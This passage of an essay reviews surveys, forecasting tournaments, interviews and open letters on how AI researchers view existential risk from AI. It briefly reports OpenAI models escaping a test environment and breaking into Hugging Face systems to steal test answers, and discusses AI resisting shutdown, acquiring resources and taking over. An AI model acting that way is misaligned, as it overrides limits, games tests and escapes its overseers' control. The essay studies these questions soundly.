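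The objection still has some force for the field as a whole. In AI Impacts' survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If the UCL respondents held the same views, only about one in seventeen of those who would give such an outcome at least a 5% chance named existential risk as their main worry. Counting all five related categories would raise that to about one in five at most. It is reasonable to say that many AI researchers think a catastrophe is a real possibility, but misleading to say that most of them live in fear of it.

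### Whether researchers see AI as "normal technology"

O’Donovan and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the blank box. They take researchers' focus on how people use AI as a sign that researchers tend to view it as "normal technology", not as a potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to have large but gradual effects, and think people can stay in control of it.

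Some respondents clearly do think this way. One, whose answer was classed as malicious use, said they worried about what people do with much "more 'stupid' AI", not about a rogue superintelligence. Hype and the public's misunderstanding of AI were also common answers, and the people who gave them presumably think others overestimate the technology.

But the inference doesn't follow for most of the other answers. A worry about misuse doesn't imply anything about how powerful the misused system will be. Karanam points out that few respondents described a particular kind of misuse, so it is unclear who they thought would do what. A virus designed by terrorists using AI is an existential risk on many definitions, but it is also deliberate harm by criminals, so the team could have filed an answer expressing this fear under malicious use.

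Most respondents at the February 2026 summit on existential risk, for example, wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. If they had written that in UCL's blank box, it would have fitted best under power concentration (3.9%) or malicious use, so some very worried people could have answered the question without adding to the 3.4%.

Another result from the UCL survey fits poorly with the "normal technology" reading. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The question did not define AGI or give a date, so respondents could agree without expecting a sudden upheaval. Still, it would be odd for half of a field to think that machines will inevitably match people at most intellectual work and also to regard them as just another technology.

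Respondents' worries also varied with their belief in AGI. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who disagreed, 1% wrote about existential risk or alignment and 10% about hype. This suggests that the 3.4% could change quickly if researchers changed their minds about what AI can become. Tech Brew notes that the survey was done before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Researchers might well answer the open-ended question differently now.

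A survey by the learned society AAAI is also dated, since it records opinion in early 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the 475 members who took part thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power.

AI has progressed very quickly since then. In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A year later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

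The AAAI members' survey answer is no longer a good reason to think AGI is far away, though they could reply that the companies also trained their models to reason at length, rather than only scaling up what they had. Their answer was also never much evidence about whether they fear existential risk, because a researcher who expects AGI to come from a new method may fear it as much as one who expects it to come from more computing power.

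### Optimists who see large risks

People can also cite UCL's question about AI's risks and benefits to argue that researchers are calm. According to Tech Brew, 54% of respondents said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were roughly equal, and 9% said the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues add the first two groups together and report that 87% think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. It would be equally correct to add the last two groups and report that 42% think the risks are at least as great as the benefits.

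Neither total shows how large people think the risks are. Two researchers who think the benefits outweigh the risks give the same answer, even if one expects small benefits and tiny risks while the other expects AI to cure most diseases and also thinks it could end civilisation.

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard avoided this problem in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025) by measuring risk and benefit separately. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, whom they found through published papers, and compared them with members of the public. Their response rate was 8%. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. Someone who rates both risks and benefits highly ends up in a different group from someone who rates both low, even though the two would cancel out in the same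 way on a single scale. O’Donovan and colleagues give the sizes of the five groups:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists, about two in five, saw both high risks and high benefits, twice as many as were simply positive. Scientists were more likely than the public to be positive, but also much more likely to be ambivalent. The risks were social ones in general, so the ambivalent scientists weren't necessarily thinking of extinction. But the result undermines the common assumption that researchers can't be both enthusiastic about AI and seriously worried about it. AI Impacts found the same mixture among the optimists it surveyed.

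Comparisons with the public also show that experts' optimism is mostly about benefits. UCL borrowed some of its questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, in which 28% thought the risks outweigh the benefits, three times the share among researchers. In the same survey, 36% of the public didn't believe that AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. But both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

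The surveys took place a year apart, and one was worldwide while the other was British, so small differences between them mean little. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, and were surprised by how much the two groups agreed about risk.

The Pew Research Center found much the same in the United States. Its 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared the public with 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation, so an expert's optimism about AI is a poor guide to whether they oppose regulating it.

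Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, which suggests that the public, like researchers, has more than one worry about AI.

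### What researchers want done

In UCL's survey, about 40% of respondents disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more in favour of speed than the rest, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry. Only one in twenty of them named either, however, so the support for speed could easily have come from those who named neither.

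Respondents also had views on who should control AI and who should answer for it:

- Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the real world.
- A majority thought the technology industry has too much say in the priorities of AI research.
- Most wanted advanced models to be open-source, a term that the survey left undefined.
- Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images.

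A researcher might hold any of these views with or without a fear of extinction. The same goes for the 77% of AAAI's respondents who would put AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. Many more researchers support caution than name existential risk as their main worry, so neither group's size is a good guide to the other's. People in companies were also more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Yet existential risk was the main worry of about 3% in both groups, according to Karanam, so UCL's data don't support the idea that this fear is found mainly in industry.

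In the November 2026 survey, a majority favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This seems to show that the field has become more cautious, but the figure can't establish that opinion has shifted since 2024, because the summary of the report names no sponsor and gives no sample size, response rate or question wording. Sandle presented the result as a sign that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", but AI Impacts had already found unease beyond that group in 2023.

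The share of respondents on the cautious side appears to rise across the surveys, though this may not be a real trend. It was 35% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 40% in UCL's, 49% in Field's and more than half in November 2026.

But these results don't establish that researchers became more cautious, because the questions were different each time and at least the first three surveys used different kinds of sample. A person who is happy with the current pace of AI would not choose "slower" in AI Impacts' survey but might well reject "as quickly as possible" in UCL's. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents wanted a slower pace and 27% preferred the current one. If both groups had rejected maximum speed, the total would have been 62%, well above the roughly 40% that UCL found a year later. That comparison would suggest that researchers became less cautious between 2023 and 2024, but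 the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion either.

To measure a real shift, a survey team would have to ask similar samples the same question in different years and get similar response rates. AI Impacts is best placed to do this, and the 2024 results that Grace has promised would be the baseline.

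## Forecasting panels and interviews on why experts disagree

A survey records what people think before they discuss the question with others. If experts disagree about existential risk because some of them haven't heard the best arguments, a few months of discussion should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has tried this twice, and the disagreement barely narrowed either time.

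### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts on subjects like these. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. Over four stages, the participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. FRI gave prizes for good written arguments, so participants had a reason to persuade each other.

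Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize for it, FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for long-range questions. Participants also had to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and they scored well if their predictions were close.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the median forecasts. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of all people within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

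| Forecast | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but lower than the 5% that conference authors gave AI Impacts, perhaps because those authors were also counting permanent disempowerment. A future in which billions of people live under machine control wouldn't count as extinction in the tournament.

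In the teams' written summaries, some forecasters doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, because progress might depend on further breakthroughs. Others thought it would be extremely hard for any AI to kill nearly everyone. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to devote resources to hunting them down. Their opponents replied that an AI could use engineered viruses, nuclear weapons or some new technology, that it might want to stop people from switching it off, and that it might only have to succeed once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would keep AI away from critical systems because of the risk, or hand the systems over because AI would run them more efficiently.

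*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the four months, "neither side materially moved the other's views".

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. But that was only five people, and people who predict others' forecasts well aren't necessarily right about the risk. The superforecasters predicted others' forecasts better than the experts did, mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which is similar to what critics say about the AI safety community.

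The superforecasters still cared about AI risk despite their low estimates. FRI asked everyone how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. When FRI asked about dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. They seem to have favored AI in the first exercise because they thought it was neglected, not because they thought it was the greatest danger.

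### Eight weeks on a single question

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that nobody had changed their mind because many participants hadn't really come across the arguments about AI before. He added that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a clever person to absorb them.

FRI's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was a good test of this. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts to discuss only AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

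Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a permanent loss of control in which large numbers of people go on living. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though not necessarily because of anything the sceptics said. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

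The result is strong evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for these sceptics. But FRI chose people who already disagreed strongly, and discussion might more easily move someone in the middle. FRI found the worried participants through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so 25% is not a typical expert's estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They wanted questions that would mostly be settled by 2030, so that nobody would have to wait until 2100 to find out who was right.

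Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux, a question whose answer would change her estimate, with a 20% chance of being answered "yes". She would lower her estimate to 6.2% after a "yes" and raise it to 29.7% after a "no". Weighted by their chances, the two figures must average 25%, or she would already have a reason to change her estimate. For a sceptic at 1%, a comparable question might raise the estimate to 3.4% after a "yes" and lower it to 0.4% after a "no". At least half of the participants in each group had a crux about as informative as this or better. Even a good crux would therefore leave most people clearly on their own side of the disagreement.

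One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The worried group would be reassured by years of progress without one. Still, on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by only a little, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

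Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The worried group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would be seen to seek power. The often-debated economic effects of AI weren't a strong crux for either group. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This might be because they trust their peers' judgement or because they would feel pressure to agree. Rosenberg and colleagues think trust is the more likely reason.

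The sceptics and the worried group both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. They disagreed about how soon this would transform the world. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

The two groups were also much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Some of this agreement comes from the longer list of disasters, since people can agree on the total probability while expecting different disasters. But one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and it's hard to call people complacent when they see a 30% chance of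 such an outcome.

The two groups' forecasts rested on different ideas of what normally happens. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents when humans arrived, and expected the same when something cleverer than humans appears. The working paper *Why They Disagree*, which analyses debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, also traces the disagreement about existential risk mainly to different beliefs about cause and effect. People who start from such different assumptions could agree on every fact about today's AI and still disagree about the risk of extinction.

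The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that repeatedly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the wave from May and June 2026, which included a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, but none about extinction. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

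The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%.

### Whose forecasts have been better

Experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely, so it matters who has been right about the speed of AI. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI, the experts had given an average chance of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts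 had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

This is a weaker reason to trust the experts about extinction than it seems, because over all the questions in their fields, they were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The real price was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for green technology.

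More recent results also favour the people who expected AI to advance quickly. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and quickly surpasses people, was among the most accurate forecasts. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

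Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the conclusion that sceptics underestimated the pace of progress suits Todd's views. But Todd's forecasts were also too slow. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised researchers even more. Todd cites the 2024 wave of AI Impacts' survey, in which the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

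Although some forecasts were too low, the research group Epoch AI found that the median predictions in a survey about the end of 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, the median prediction was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The biggest miss was on a test called Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

The experts have therefore earned more trust than the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but it's much less clear that they have on extinction. For AI to kill everyone, it would have to become very capable, do something lethal, and succeed before people could stop it. Test scores are evidence mainly about the first condition.

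After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than in the table because these groups were smaller.) The increases suggest that a superforecaster who now accepts that AGI is coming soon should be several times more worried, but still far less worried than the typical expert.

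Todd also notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or economic output, which is what most forecasters expected. People who thought capable AI would take a long time to change the world have been right so far, even if they were wrong about how quickly AI would improve.

In the most direct check, FRI compared the tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

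### Whether knowing the literature makes people worry

Another explanation for the disagreement is that many AI researchers don't know the arguments for existential risk. Severin Field tested this in the survey of 111 AI experts. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference. Field also asked about 100 PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts and fellows of ERA:AI, a Cambridge safety programme that funded the survey. About 10% replied, and only 87 reached the last third of the questions.

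More than three-quarters of the experts thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but far fewer knew the ideas that safety researchers use to explain those risks. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system built to run a port and one built to prove theorems would both fail if someone switched them off, so both might try to prevent that. Both might also try to get more money and computing power. Only 21% of the experts knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

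People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The link is weak, though. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation, so knowing the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that researchers should be concerned was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Familiarity with the better-known "alignment problem" had almost no relation to either belief.

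Even a stronger correlation wouldn't show whether people worry because they read about AI safety or read about it because they worry. The few safety researchers in the sample were probably both worried and familiar with AI safety writing, so they could account for much of this weak correlation. It would help to see whether it holds among academics alone.

Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor measure of knowing the argument. About half (51%) of Field's experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them must have held this view without knowing the term well.

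Field also asked about Markov random fields, a technique from conventional machine learning. The people who knew it best were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. A sceptic could use this to argue that worried people don't know enough machine learning, but that conclusion isn't safe, and neither is using familiarity with safety terms to conclude that sceptics haven't done their reading.

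Field tested whether reading a warning changes people's minds by assigning each participant one of four passages at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. Only about 20 people read each passage, for less than five minutes, so Field could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign that many sceptics would be persuaded just by hearing the argument.

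FRI's paired study is stronger evidence, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and were almost exactly as sceptical at the end. Most of them weren't AI researchers, so the result might not apply to the people in Field's survey. Still, ignorance of the arguments seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

Field's other finding fits better with FRI's results. The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that it won't have goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Someone who sees AI as a tool may understand instrumental convergence well and still find it irrelevant.

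Field based the survey's statements on interviews by Vael Gates, who presented standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts in March 2022 and asked what they thought. Field had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extract the main objections from 42 transcripts, then turned them into nine statements. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical writing, which could be one reason so few knew the safety literature. But the interviews, and therefore the objections behind Field's statements, predate ChatGPT.

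### The frontier labs and the universities

A newer set of interviews shows how much researchers' expectations may depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits.

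Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If AI can build better AI, which can then build even better AI, progress might become too fast for people to understand or control. The idea that this would make all the other risks worse came up in 18 interviews. Some participants worried about one company or country gaining too much power, or about people losing their jobs, rather than about extinction.

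The count of 20 out of 25 can't establish a consensus, and Field and colleagues don't claim that it does. They invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They chose others for having written about self-improving AI. They also asked everyone directly about the risks of automating AI research, whereas University College London asked an open-ended question, so researchers could name any worry.

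The interviews are more useful for comparing the labs with the universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought that automation would take major breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field.

Participants explained this in several ways. A former frontier lab researcher said that people inside the labs had seen firsthand how fast AI was improving, and had seen repeated arguments that it would stop improving turn out to be false. Lab staff also said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. By contrast, a PhD student said that anyone who brought it up in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and one lab researcher thought that academics were afraid of losing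 funding.

If that's right, some academics may be more worried than they sound. This could help explain why some researchers give substantial probabilities of catastrophe in surveys but show little concern in public. But some participants pointed out that the labs are also under pressure, because they have to impress investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the labs, so working there might not be what convinced them.

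In Field's earlier survey, industry professionals were slightly more inclined than academics to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, so the difference between the labs and the universities isn't one between industry and academia in general. People who expect rapid progress also aren't always worried about it. The company leaders in Todd's comparison expected the fastest progress, and they are building the systems.

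Location may matter too. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just want to make money from AI. Some participants from Germany and Britain described similar scepticism and contrasted it with attitudes in Silicon Valley. However, only a few of the 25 participants could speak about other countries. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a higher median risk than respondents as a whole, which, if anything, suggests the opposite pattern there.

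## Open letters, staff statements and resignations

Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought researchers keep quiet about their worries for fear of ridicule. Open letters give them a chance to speak up together. Since 2023, AI researchers have signed four widely reported statements about the dangers of advanced AI, but adding up the signatures would be a mistake, because the signers were not all asking for the same thing.

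### Four different requests

| Statement | Date | What the signatories wanted | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | All labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 people |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | The world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | AI scientists, lab leaders and other experts |
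| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 people |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI | At least 1,134 frontier lab employees on the first day, 1,324 later |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the most urgent of the four. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly, citing propaganda, job losses and the loss of control of civilisation. Silicon Valley ignored it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted.

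The extinction statement is a single sentence and contains no demand that anyone stop anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but no leaders of Meta. Marta, the invented researcher who wants more work on controlling AI but opposes a slowdown, could sign this statement but not the pause letter.

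Adding up the totals would also count some people several times. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed the first three statements, for example. Many signatories aren't AI researchers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry among the people who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

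The two most recent statements drew very different numbers of signatures from lab employees. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current Anthropic employees who had signed, four at OpenAI, five at Google DeepMind and none at Meta. None of the 15 was a company leader. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, it already had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

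Part of the increase may reflect growing alarm. About a week before *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. But the new request was also much milder. The 15 people who signed in 2025 had asked for a ban, while the new request was only for the means to slow down later, without asking any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause".

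Even signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. A third OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" with superintelligent machines. Laura Weidinger of Google began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", a comparison close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor use to argue that AI is normal technology.

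The vague wording helped bring these people together. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while signatories could take it to mean machines that replace humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the statement was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended this because a blunter text would have attracted fewer people. The ambiguity makes the statement a poor measure of how many employees fear extinction. The strongest claim that all the signatories endorsed was that there is "a real risk" that AI develops too fast for people to understand or control it.

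### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) e-mailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Hardly any of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe.

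Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed the letter anyway. He valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he added. Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in South Africa, said people sign a document like this if they agree with it on average.

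Most of the signatories hoped to get someone's attention. Some wanted regulators to act, others wanted the public to understand how little developers know about their own systems, and one thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. They worried about misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs and people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), compared the labs unfavourably with civil engineers, who wouldn't build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it. James Koppel, by contrast, worried most about existential risk and signed hoping to get even one more person to take it seriously.

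Everyone who replied agreed that AI was advancing too fast, so the letter reflected a shared wish for caution. The sample was small and included an unusual number of people from MIT, so it can't show what proportion of the signatories feared extinction. But it does show that some didn't, so critics and advocates would both be wrong to assume that every signatory feared extinction.

### What share of the labs' staff signed

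A list of signatures shows how many people signed, but not how many could have signed and didn't. The pause letter was open to anyone with an internet connection, so its 31,810 signatories could be a large or tiny share of the people who had an opinion. The total is also uncertain, since Struckman and Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 within two months.

*Pacing the Frontier* is easier to assess, because it was only for employees of frontier AI companies. On the evening it appeared, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces the figures:

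| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

At the company with the highest share of signatories, about one employee in ten signed on the first day. The later list had 1,324 people, according to Willison. Even if all of them had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only 5% of the staff.

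The figures are rough. Trask searched the web page for each company's name, which may have counted some people twice if they also left a comment. LinkedIn depends on what people write about themselves. Its figure for OpenAI is higher than the estimate of fewer than 10,000 that Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported in February, though the company may have grown since. The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the 199 worked in other parts of Google. They would be 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 people that Google's parent company employs.

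Dividing the number of signatories by all staff could also understate researchers' concern. The signatories include a recruiter and several salespeople, but researchers may have been much more likely to sign. If half of Anthropic's employees did technical work and all the signatories were among them, about 20% of technical staff would have signed, which is still a minority.

However, employees who didn't sign the statement didn't necessarily disagree with it. Some may not have seen it on its first day, and others may have thought it too weak or preferred not to be on a public list. Of the 1,134 signatures on a copy of the list made that day, 267 were anonymous. The views of the 90% of Anthropic's employees who didn't sign are unknown, as are those of the 85% of researchers who didn't answer AI Impacts' survey.

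The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. thezvi points out that a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The signatures are therefore better evidence that people who run the labs take a loss of control seriously than that most of their employees do.

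### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, individual employees began to speak publicly in more specific terms than the statement had used. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts on X, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

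Coxon also tried to explain why such people carry on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in what is at stake. He thought people at Anthropic have, but that they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly and so feel they must build advanced AI first. Coxon was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down, but he thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making AI models more capable.

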